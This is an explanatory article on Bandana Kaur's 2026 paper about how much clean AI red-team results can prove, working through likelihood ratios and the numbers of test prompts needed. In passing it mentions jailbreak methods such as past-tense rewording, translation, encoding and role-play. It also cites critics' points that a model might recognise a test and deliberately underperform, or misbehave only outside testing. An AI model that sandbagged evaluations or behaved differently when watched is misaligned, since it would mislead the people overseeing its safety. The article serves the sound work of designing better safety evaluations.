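# Bandana Kaur's paper on what AI red-team evaluations can and cannot prove

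## What did the paper claim, and what was it answering?

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to make an AI model produce harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and often cite the results as grounds for releasing it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper by the security researcher Bandana Kaur, is about what follows when the testers find nothing wrong. Kaur calculates how much that result should change anyone's belief that the model is safe, and her answer depends almost entirely on how rare the harm is.

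*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used it for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI developers then borrowed it from computer security. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers many practices. Some red teams are hand-picked experts, some are crowdworkers working to a time limit, and some are language models that write attacks on other models.

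Kaur also counts passive benchmarks, which are lists of test prompts that stay the same however the model answers. AdvBench, a widely used public one, has 520 hostile prompts. A human attacker can rephrase a request that the model refuses, but a tester running AdvBench just moves on to the next prompt.

Either way, the evaluation needs a scoring rule, which is a procedure for deciding which answers count as harmful. It may rely on a human grader or an automatic classifier. As Feffer and colleagues point out, developers train some of these classifiers on older collections of offensive dialogue that cover only certain kinds of offensive reply, so a harmful answer of another kind can go uncounted.

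The harm rate, *p*, is the share of trials in which the model produces output that the scoring rule counts as harmful. The security company Gray Swan publishes current examples in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its safety tests. In its chemical-weapons test, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. A clean result is a test in which the scoring rule counted no output as harmful. The true harm rate may still be above zero after a clean result, and most of Kaur's argument is about how high it could be.

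### The author and the paper's reception

According to her Sessionize profile for conference organisers, Bandana Kaur is 18, lives in Delhi and works as a Security Research Engineer at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. She was also a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, where she studied how well language models' guardrails withstand attacks.

Kaur's employer, APIsec, sells automated security testing. Its software maps a customer's applications, AI agents and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), runs real attacks on them, and reports the ones that succeed, with evidence the customer can replay. After the customer fixes a flaw, the software runs the same attack again. With ordinary software, that second run is strong evidence that the fix works, because a server that now checks who owns a record will normally refuse the same request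 every time. It would be much weaker evidence with a language model, whose output is partly random and which may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth, so Kaur works with rates. APIsec has a commercial interest in adversarial testing, but the paper does little to promote it, because Kaur applies her limit on what testing can prove to attackers who adapt as well as to fixed lists of prompts.

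Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, dates the paper to 23 July 2026, ten days before the European Union's powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August. Kaur offers a conference talk on the paper, titled "Evidential Ceilings". Nobody has commented on the paper's Hugging Face page, and no model, dataset or collection on the site links to it. So the serious objections come from work that critics of red-teaming published before she wrote it.

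### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Kaur measures evidence by how much it changes the odds. For example, suppose a used car has either a sound starter motor, which works every morning, or a faulty one, which fails at random on half of all mornings. If the buyer considers the two equally likely, the prior odds (the odds before any test) that the starter is faulty are 1 to 1.

The car starts on the first morning. The probability of this was 1/2 if the starter was faulty and 1 if it was sound. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1/2. The buyer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get new odds of 1 to 2. If the car starts three mornings in a row, the ratio is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the odds fall to 1 to 8, a one in nine probability that the starter is faulty.

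A bit is the amount of evidence that doubles or halves the odds, so three good mornings carry three bits. If a mechanic had already put the odds at 4 to 1 that the starter was faulty, the same three mornings would have left them at 4 to 8, a one-in-three chance of a fault. The buyer and the mechanic reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Measuring evidence in bits lets Kaur work out the weight of a test result without first deciding how suspicious anyone should be.

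If a faulty starter fails on only one morning in a thousand, three good mornings multiply the odds that it is faulty by about 0.997, which hardly changes them. The buyer would need 693 good mornings in a row, nearly two years, to collect one bit of evidence.

In Kaur's version, the faulty starter is a risky model, the sound starter is an acceptable model, and each morning is a prompt. In most of her calculations, the acceptable model also produces harm, but half as often as the risky one, so each clean answer is weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. If the "sound" starter also failed on a quarter of all mornings, one good morning would multiply the odds of a faulty starter by 2/3 instead of 1/2.

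### The thesis

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. For a clean result on a passive benchmark, the ceiling depends on the harm rate the developer is worried about.

A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in a hundred would have about a 0.5% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate that high. A model that fails on one prompt in ten thousand would complete it cleanly about 95% of the time. A far safer model would do so only slightly more often, so a developer learns almost nothing from a clean result about which of these two models they have.

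A boundary rate lies between these cases. Below it, no passive benchmark that fits the budget can supply the required evidence. The developer can calculate this rate with a short formula after settling how strong the evidence must be, how many prompts the budget allows, and how much safer an acceptable model is than an unacceptable one. This can be done before the test begins, while there is still time to change the design.

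Kaur argues that passing a safety test does not prove that a model is safe, but she also calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless "an overcorrection". Above the boundary, she argues, a benchmark of modest size can certify a model for a given category of harm, and a clean result can even outweigh a single reproduced failure. Below the boundary, she says "the field should stop trying" to certify with benchmarks and should rely on other kinds of evidence.

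Kaur uses "certify" to mean that the result meets a standard of evidence chosen in advance, for one category of harm, under one fixed scoring rule, with roughly independent trials. Reading it as "shown to be safe" greatly overstates her claim.

### The critics of red-teaming

Kaur's bibliography omits most of the critics whose arguments bear on this thesis, so the paper responds more to a general attitude than to particular opponents.

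Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, made the charge of "security theater", meaning a show of security that reassures people without protecting them. They compared six red-teaming exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found little agreement about what red-teaming was for or how to do it. Subject experts generally had few limits on time or computing power. Crowdworkers had time limits, and some of them kept returning to whichever risk most easily produced a harmful answer, so risks that take more work to trigger may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and only one led to a full published dataset, of 38,961 attacks.

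Even so, they do not reject red-teaming, but they object to its use as an answer to every regulatory worry. Their list of questions for future red teams includes what threshold of risk is acceptable. Kaur's method puts that question in numerical terms, but it needs an accurate count of independent trials, which the crowdworker example shows can be hard to get. A thousand attempts at the same easy target count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials, and they provide little or no evidence about the other risks.

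Kaur's paper conflicts more directly with *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET grants that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but argues that red-teaming of language models, as currently practised, gives neither concrete assurance of safety nor quantifiable results about risk. People nonetheless hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Kaur can accept most of this, at least for rare harms, but not the claim about quantifiable results, because a clean run over a known number of independent trials gives an upper limit on the harm rate under that test.

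The hardest objection for Kaur comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. They argue that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they may just not have found the right way to ask. Their best example is CyberSecEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. They conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a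 model can do, and that more thorough testing of the same kind will not change this. They make a partial exception for misuse by humans, which evaluators could in principle assess if they were reliably better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities.

This doesn't refute the more hopeful half of Kaur's argument, because the two arguments concern different quantities. Her formula puts an upper limit on how often a model produces harm under the procedure the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart ask what the model would do under the best procedure anyone might later find. With a bigger sample, the original CyberSecEval test would have measured the 5% more precisely, but it would not have revealed the 71%. Their objection does reduce what a developer can do with a certified result, particularly for catastrophic harms, where a determined attacker will look for the better procedure.

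Other critics object to the narrow scope of red-teaming. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early edition of the International AI Safety Report, noted that red teams had missed various faults in general-purpose models and that some harms arise only once a system is in wide use. It treated red-teaming as one assessment tool among several. Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers focus on flaws in single models and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. A clean result from testing a model on its own is weak evidence about a product built around it, however many prompts the testers used.

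Kaur cites *Comparison requires valid measurement*, in which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, counts as a measurement of safety. They note that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. Their question comes before any arithmetic about sample size, and Kaur partly concedes this in the list of conditions.

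### Three conditions for inferring safety

Kaur argues that a test result can support a claim about safety in use only if there are enough trials, the prompts are representative, and the results generalise beyond the prompts used. Her formula deals with the first condition. The number of trials must be large enough for the harm rate in question, and the trials must be close to independent. Ten paraphrases of one request count as fewer than ten independent trials, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest.

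The prompts must also resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that produces harm on only one type of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the real traffic. The test will probably find no harm, even though the harm rate in use is close to 100%. Adding more prompts from the same source does not fix this, just as the car's buyer could try the starter on any number of summer mornings without learning whether it fails in frost. The developer needs a separate reason to think that the test and the real traffic are alike.

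Generalisation is about whether the model has learned the right thing. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its usual wording but comply when someone puts it in the past tense, translates it into a less common language, encodes it or presents it as role-play. Researchers have published attacks of all these kinds. Kaur calls refusing particular wordings "behavioral safety" and avoiding the harm itself, whatever the wording, "structural safety". To find out which a model has, testers can rewrite each prompt in several ways and check whether the model still refuses, and compare how often familiar and new families of attack succeed.

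The jump from 5% to 71% in the cybersecurity test is a failure of generalisation, or close to one, because a result obtained with one method did not carry over to another. Kaur thinks existing institutions have given generalisation the most attention. She looked at the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation programme, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the pre-release tests run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. She judged that all three address generalisation more directly than they address representative prompts or the number of trials.

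## How much can a test with no failures show?

Kaur uses p_u for the harm rate of a risky model, a rate the developer considers unacceptable, and p_s for the lower harm rate of an acceptable model. The improvement ratio, r, is p_s divided by p_u. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, so if a rate of one harmful answer in a hundred is unacceptable, one in two hundred is acceptable.

A model with harm rate p gives a harmless answer to a single prompt with probability 1 − p. When the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the model completes n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a clean result, therefore,

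likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and an unacceptable failure rate of one in a hundred, the risky model has about a 0.5% chance of a clean result and the acceptable model about a 7.4% chance, a likelihood ratio of 0.073. For someone who began at even odds, a clean result changes the odds that the model is risky to 0.073 to 1. The probability falls from 50% to about 7% (0.073 divided by 1.073).

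If the unacceptable rate is one in a thousand, the same clean result is much weaker evidence. The risky model has a 59% chance of producing it and the acceptable model a 77% chance. The ratio of those chances is 0.77, so the probability of "risky" falls only to about 44%. The statistician I. J. Good estimated that the smallest change in odds people notice in everyday life is a factor of about 1.3, which is almost exactly the change here.

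| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean result if risky | Chance of a clean result if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "risky" afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

A sceptic who began 90% sure that the model was risky would end up about 40% sure in the first row and 87% sure in the second.

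Real models can have any harm rate, and a model that fails on 0.7% of prompts fits neither hypothesis when p_u is 1% and p_s is 0.5%. Outside that gap, the simplification is cautious because the formula understates how strongly a clean result favours "acceptable". A risky model with a harm rate above p_u would be less likely to pass cleanly, and an acceptable model with a rate below p_s would be more likely to.

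### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's evidential ceiling is the most that one result can change belief in either direction. A ratio of 0.073 lowers the odds of "risky" by a factor of about 14, which is as large a change as a ratio of 14 would make in raising them.

Each harmless answer multiplies the odds of "risky" by (1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s), which is slightly less than 1. In Kaur's usual case, where r is 1/2, this lowers the odds by about 0.5% when the unacceptable rate is one in a hundred, and by only 0.05% when it is one in a thousand. Each harmful answer multiplies the odds by p_u/p_s, which is 1/r, so in the usual case it doubles them however rare the harm is. Because every failure raises the odds, no result from 520 prompts can be stronger evidence for "acceptable" than a result with no failures.

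A tester cannot raise the ceiling by reworking the results afterwards. Suppose the tester reports only that the model failed at most once in the 520 prompts. At an unacceptable rate of one in a hundred, no failures would give a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and exactly one failure would give 0.146. The combined report gives 0.126, a weighted average of the two, and an average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme number in it. The same is true of any other way of grouping, weighting or summarising the 520 labels.

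Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Its best-known version concerns the average information in a signal, which is not enough here because one unusual result could exceed a limit on the average. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a reference paper by van Erven and Harremoës (2012), contains the version needed for Kaur's ceiling. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, each identified by a number called its order. The divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio that any outcome can give, which is the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that processing cannot increase the divergence of any order from zero to infinity.

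This limit applies to a tester who has only the 520 labels, "harmful" or "harmless". A tester who goes back to the model's actual answers can score them with a new rule, which may distinguish between answers that the old rule labelled the same. This is a new measurement with its own values of p_u and p_s, so its limit may be higher or lower.

### Two theorems and a boundary

Suppose the developer has settled on an evidence threshold, τ, which is the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach or go below. (The choice depends on the cost of releasing an unsafe model and on the prior odds.) A τ of 0.5 requires the test to halve the odds of "risky", and a τ of 0.01 requires it to divide them by a hundred. The number of trials must then satisfy

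((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ ≤ τ

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by one of them reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))

For small harm rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The denominator is therefore close to −p_u + p_s, which equals −p_u(1 − r), and the required number of trials is

n ≈ −ln τ / (p_u(1 − r))

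If p_u is one in a hundred and r and τ are both 0.5, the approximation gives 0.693 divided by 0.005, or about 139 clean trials. The exact formula gives 138. If p_u is one in a thousand, the exact answer is 1,386. Because p_u is in the denominator, a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many clean trials.

This is the content of Kaur's Theorem 1. For any unacceptable harm rate above zero, there is a finite number of independent trials at which a clean result meets the threshold. In symbols:

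if n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)), then the likelihood ratio is at most τ.

Theorem 2 brings in the budget. Let N_max be the largest number of approximately independent trials that the developer can afford. Setting n equal to N_max and solving for the harm rate gives the boundary rate, p_min:

p_min = (1 − τ^(1/N_max)) / (1 − r·τ^(1/N_max)) ≈ −ln τ / (N_max(1 − r))

If p_u is below p_min, the likelihood ratio of a clean result stays above the threshold τ for every benchmark size n up to the budget N_max, so no passive benchmark within the budget can meet the threshold.

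With 100,000 trials, and with r and τ both at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If a developer wants to divide the odds by a hundred instead of halving them, the boundary rises to about 9.2 in 100,000, so the test can provide this stronger evidence only for more common harms.

A clean result still provides some evidence when the unacceptable rate is below the boundary. If that rate is one in 100,000, a clean run of 100,000 trials has a likelihood ratio of about 0.61, which narrowly misses the threshold of 0.5. It would lower someone's probability that the failure rate is unacceptable from 50% to 38%. The boundary also depends on the number of trials, and a developer who could run a million independent trials would have one ten times lower. A program can send a model a million prompts, but writing a million that each test something different is much harder, so computing power may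 not be the main obstacle.

Kaur calls her mathematics "elementary" and does not claim it is new. She traces the bound behind both theorems to a 1983 medical paper. She describes her contribution as drawing out what the bound means for the design of evaluations and locating the boundary from both sides, which seems fair. Anyone who has taken a first course in probability could check the derivation. The harder question is whether a real test supplies the numbers the formula needs.

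### How much depends on r

Rare harms are hard to test for even when r is lower than Kaur's usual value of 0.5. It is easier to tell a rate of one in a thousand from zero than from half that rate, but lowering r to zero only raises the factor (1 − r) from 0.5 to 1, which halves the required number of trials. At one in a thousand, with τ at 0.5, the number drops from 1,386 to 693, the same as in the car example, where the sound starter never failed. The number of trials still grows in proportion to 1/p_u, even when the alternative is a perfect model.

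Raising r has a worse effect than lowering it. At r = 0.9, where the acceptable rate is nine-tenths of the unacceptable one, the developer needs five times as many trials as at r = 0.5, and the number grows without limit as the two rates approach each other.

For a test of fixed size, r affects the strength of the evidence more than "only halves" might suggest. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, make the same calculation with r at zero for an imaginary coding assistant. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random, and an aligned one never would. After 1,000 clean tests, even odds that the assistant is misaligned fall to less than 1 in 20,000. With r at 0.5, they would fall only to about 1 in 154, because lowering r from 0.5 to zero halves the trials needed for a given ratio, which is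 equivalent to squaring the ratio from a fixed number of trials. But if the misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on only one task in 10,000, the likelihood ratio after 1,000 clean tests would be 0.90 even with r at zero.

Kovařík and colleagues call this a "naïve" safety case. It assumes that a misaligned model misbehaves at the same rate in every test, which would be false for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. They also ask whether 1 in 20,000 is good enough, since a misaligned assistant would be expected to write insecure code about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

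The choice of r also affects whether a developer can count on getting a clean result. When r is 0.5 and the test is just long enough to meet the threshold, an acceptable model's chance of passing cleanly is approximately τ. For example, if the unacceptable failure rate is one in a hundred, dividing the odds by a hundred takes 915 clean trials. A model that fails on one prompt in two hundred, which is acceptable by definition, would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time. A model that fails on one in a hundred would do so about 0.01% of the time. A clean result would therefore be strong evidence, but the developer of a merely acceptable model would almost never get one.

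Above the boundary, a benchmark can certify a model, but the models that pass will mostly be much safer than the standard requires. A model whose harm rate is at most a tenth of the unacceptable rate has a far better chance of passing. At r = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the required number of trials falls to about 510, and a model exactly at the acceptable rate would complete them without a failure about 60% of the time.

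### The scoring rule helps to set the harm rate

Both p_u and p_s are rates of *counted* harm, so they depend on the scoring rule as well as the model. A stricter rule, which counts more answers as harmful, raises both. If r stays about the same, fewer trials are needed, and a category of harm can move from below the boundary to above it.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how large the effect can be. They attacked two of Meta's Llama models with AdvBench's 520 prompts and gave the same answers to eight automatic evaluators. One attack added a computer-generated string of text to each prompt. For that attack on Llama-3, the counted harm rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One of the evaluators, a language model, rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting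 only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Suppose a developer regards a model with those scores as unacceptable, can run at most 520 trials, and wants a clean result to divide the odds by a hundred. With r at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.75%. For the same model and the same answers, the stricter cutoff gives a p_u of 4.6%, so 194 clean trials are enough. The laxer cutoff gives a p_u of 1.3%, which would require 702 clean trials, more than the developer can run.

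Using the stricter rule changes the claim that the developer certifies. Suppose one rule counts only complete instructions for making a poison, and another also counts any useful technical hint. The broader category may well be common enough to certify. But if a clean result shows that hints are probably rarer than one in a thousand, it shows only that complete instructions are probably rarer than one in a thousand too. To show that they are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need separate evidence about how often a hint leads to the full instructions.

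A higher count can also come from an evaluator's mistakes rather than a stricter standard. OpenAI's moderation tool, which produced the 7.7%, flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that a human annotator had judged harmless. A simple search for refusal phrases identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier that produced the 1.9% missed 16 of the 26 answers that the annotator had judged harmful, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, and they treat these judgments as a reference point, not as the truth. Still, if an evaluator overlooks most misinformation, a test with no failures would be weak evidence that a model doesn't produce it, however many prompts were used.

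Even the wording of an AI judge's instructions can decide whether a test finds any failures. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions for one judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. With each version, the judge scored the same saved answers from six models to 400 hostile requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For MiniMax M2, the safest model in the set, the judge found no harmful answers with one version and 4.2%, or more than a dozen, with two others.

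Zhang had no human judgments to compare with, so the experiment cannot show which version was most accurate. The effect on counted rates also varied by subject, reaching 39.6 percentage points for copyright but only 4.3 for chemical and biological harms. The smaller effect is somewhat reassuring because mistakes in those categories would be the most dangerous, but 4.3 points is still large compared with an average counted rate of 5.5%.

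Evaluators can miss harmful answers or flag safe ones, and the two errors affect a clean result differently. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of resistance to hostile prompts, the automatic judges missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If misses fell at random, the counted harm rate would be 83.6% of the true one, and a developer could compensate with about 20% more prompts. False alarms are a bigger obstacle because, if they occurred independently at that rate, even a perfectly safe model would have less than a 1% chance of a clean result on ten prompts. The benchmark's designers accepted extra false alarms to reduce misses. They warn against treating its absolute rates as precise and instead grade models relative to a fixed reference.

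A relative grade can still be useful, but Kaur's formula requires the actual harm rates, scored by the same rule under both hypotheses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns about "apples-to-oranges" comparisons. That warning applies to r because a ratio of two harm rates means little if different scoring rules produced them.

### What independence does in the proof

The derivation's step from 1 − p to (1 − p)ⁿ requires independence. A model's chance of passing two prompts is (1 − p)² only if passing the first makes it no more likely to pass the second, which isn't true when the prompts are paraphrases of one request.

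In an extreme case, the 520 prompts might form 52 families of ten, and the model might always treat prompts in the same family alike. The test then contains 52 independent trials. At an unacceptable rate of one in a hundred, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.77 instead of 0.073. Overcounting the trials by a factor of ten has the same effect as ignoring a tenfold drop in the harm rate.

Real test sets fall somewhere between this and full independence. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harmful queries for overlapping text and found 38 redundant, all from one of its four sources. With the remaining 162 queries, the likelihood ratio of a clean result at one in a hundred would be 0.44 instead of 0.37. That is a modest loss, but comparing text finds only prompts with similar wording, and two prompts with no phrase in common may still depend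 on the same weakness in the model.

Repeating a prompt is an even less reliable way to add trials. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers gave models each prompt three times. They saw no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several pairs failed all three times. Suppose, to simplify, that a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A tester who draws 520 prompts at random has about a 99.5% chance of finding a failure, while one who draws a single prompt and repeats it 520 times has a 1% chance.

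Related prompts make a clean result more likely from either kind of model, which usually brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. This weakens Theorem 1 more than Theorem 2. A developer who counts 1,386 related prompts as 1,386 independent trials may wrongly believe that a clean result has met the threshold. The impossibility result still holds, because the dependence raises the boundary and leaves even more harms below it. Lowering the boundary would require a method that finds rare harms in substantially fewer than the roughly 1/p trials that random sampling takes. Kaur says that discovering such a method would overturn her limit. Testers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers are, in effect, looking for one.

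## How many test prompts does each safety claim need?

A developer whose model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts could report the result in three ways. They could say, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.57%. They could say that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would have had a 59% chance of the same result. Or they could say that the odds of a risky model, if "risky" means one failure in a thousand, have fallen by 23%. All three statements are correct, but the first sounds much more reassuring than the other two.

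Each statement falls under a different standard of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses all three standards, and the number of prompts a developer needs depends on which one they want to meet.

### Three standards for one result

An upper confidence bound is the highest harm rate that a result leaves reasonably open. For a clean result at 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a model would have had exactly a 5% chance of passing all n prompts:

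upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability depends on what the reader believed before the test. (The two figures nearly coincide for someone who began by thinking every harm rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, but hardly anyone believes that about a commercial model.)

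False certification is a clean result from a model whose harm rate is in fact unacceptable. If that rate is p, the probability of false certification is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a rate of one in a thousand, it is 59.4%. To keep the probability at or below a chosen limit, φ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln φ / ln(1 − p)

This is the upper-bound formula solved for a different unknown. After 299 prompts with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1%, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts has just under a 5% chance of passing a test of that length. A developer can calculate an upper bound after a test of any size, but to cap false certification they have to choose an unacceptable failure rate before testing and then run enough prompts to detect it.

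The likelihood ratio compares how probable the test results are under the unacceptable model with how probable they are under the acceptable one, and it must be at or below the evidence threshold, τ. For 520 prompts with no failures, the ratio was 0.073 when the unacceptable failure rate was one in 100 and 0.77 when it was one in 1,000.

A test can look stronger than it is if we ignore how often an acceptable model would pass. With 299 prompts, a risky model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of passing, but an acceptable model with half that rate has only a 22% chance. Because a clean result is unlikely from either model, it lowers the odds that the tested model is risky by a factor of only about 4.5. Someone who was 90% sure the model was risky before the test would still be 67% sure after it passed, even though the probability of false certification was below 5%.

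### The claims table

Kaur sets out the required numbers in a table, with r at 0.5 and independent trials throughout. These are its main rows:

| What the clean result must achieve | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of "risky" (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
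| Cut the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of prompts needed grows about tenfold from one column to the next, in proportion to the rarity of the harm. It grows much more slowly down the rows. Every clean answer multiplies the odds by the same factor, so cutting the odds a hundredfold takes only twice as many prompts as cutting them tenfold. With 100,000 independent trials, a developer could meet every standard in the table for a harm rate of one in 10,000, but none of them for one in 100,000.

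Kaur's full table also has a row for an upper bound at 95% confidence, with "any n" in every column. Any number of clean prompts does give an upper bound, but with ten prompts the bound is 26%. To get a bound below the rate at the head of a column, a developer needs as many prompts as for the 5% cap on false certification. A laboratory worried about a rate of one in 10,000 can report an upper bound of one in 174 after a clean run of AdvBench, which is more than fifty times that rate.

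Kaur calls the table a "claims ladder" and asks laboratories to report the highest row their test supports. But the order of the rows depends on r, the ratio of the acceptable rate to the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is one in a hundred and r is a tenth instead of half, cutting the odds tenfold takes 255 prompts, fewer than the 299 needed to cap false certification. A laboratory should therefore state its r along with the row.

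### Where the threshold comes from

How far the odds should fall depends on how harmful it would be to release a risky model compared with delaying an acceptable one. Kaur uses L for the first harm divided by the second.

Let P be the probability, after the test, that the model is risky. Releasing it is the better choice when

P × cost of a missed danger ≤ (1 − P) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) and by the cost of a missed danger gives

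P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left-hand side is the odds of "risky" after the test, which equal the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is risky. Then τ is 0.01, and the regulator will approve the model once the odds that it is risky fall to 1 to 100. This takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

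A regulator who began with odds of 1 to 200 would get a τ of 2. Running no test gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which already satisfies that, so the rule would allow the model to be released untested. This follows from the rule, since the regulator was already confident enough to release the model. But a developer who chooses their own prior odds could easily use this to avoid the test.

The three figures also apply to harms of different severity, because L stays at 100 while the harm rate falls. Releasing a risky model that causes harm a tenth as often does a tenth of the damage, unless each incident is ten times as bad. If severity were fixed, an L of 100 at a harm rate of one in a hundred would become an L of 10 at one in a thousand, and the regulator would need 4,602 prompts instead of 9,204.

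Kaur's usual r of 0.5 is poorly suited to severe harms. Suppose damage is proportional to the harm rate, and a risky model would do three times as much damage as good. A model with half that harm rate would still do one and a half times as much damage as good, so it would be hard to call it acceptable. The more severe the harm, the further the acceptable rate needs to be below the risky one.

Britain's nuclear industry has a much wider gap between its two limits, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". A year of running a reactor isn't comparable to a prompt, but the ratio between the limits can still be used, and it gives an r of 0.01. With that r, the regulator would need 46,515 prompts at one in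 10,000 instead of 92,097. A model exactly at the acceptable rate would pass about 95% of the time, compared with about 1% when r is 0.5.

### Which harm rate must the test rule out?

Kaur's proof of Theorem 2, her impossibility result, uses the harm rate p only as the hypothesised rate of a risky model, p_u. But she states the theorem in terms of the harm rate that a category "exhibits" under the scoring rule, which sounds like the model's true harm rate. She reinforces that impression by saying that she cannot assert that any rate for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms falls below the boundary, because these rates are largely unmeasured.

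The two readings of p in Theorem 2 lead to opposite conclusions about a very safe model. Suppose that a model's true harm rate is one in ten million and that the developer needs to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. A tenfold cut in the odds takes 4,602 clean prompts, and the model has a 99.95% chance of completing them without a failure, so the test works well. But if p meant the true rate, the model would lie far below the boundary for any feasible test, and being so safe would make it impossible to certify.

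The true-rate reading also causes problems for common harms. Kaur says a clean AdvBench run would entitle a laboratory to claim a tenfold shift towards safety in a category whose "base rate" is 1%. But a model that really failed on 1% of prompts would have only about a 0.5% chance of a clean run.

Theorem 2 is correct when p is the smallest harm rate that would be unacceptable. Any higher rate is easier to rule out with the same test. The smallest unacceptable rate can't be found by measuring the model, because it depends on how bad each harmful answer would be and how often people will use the model.

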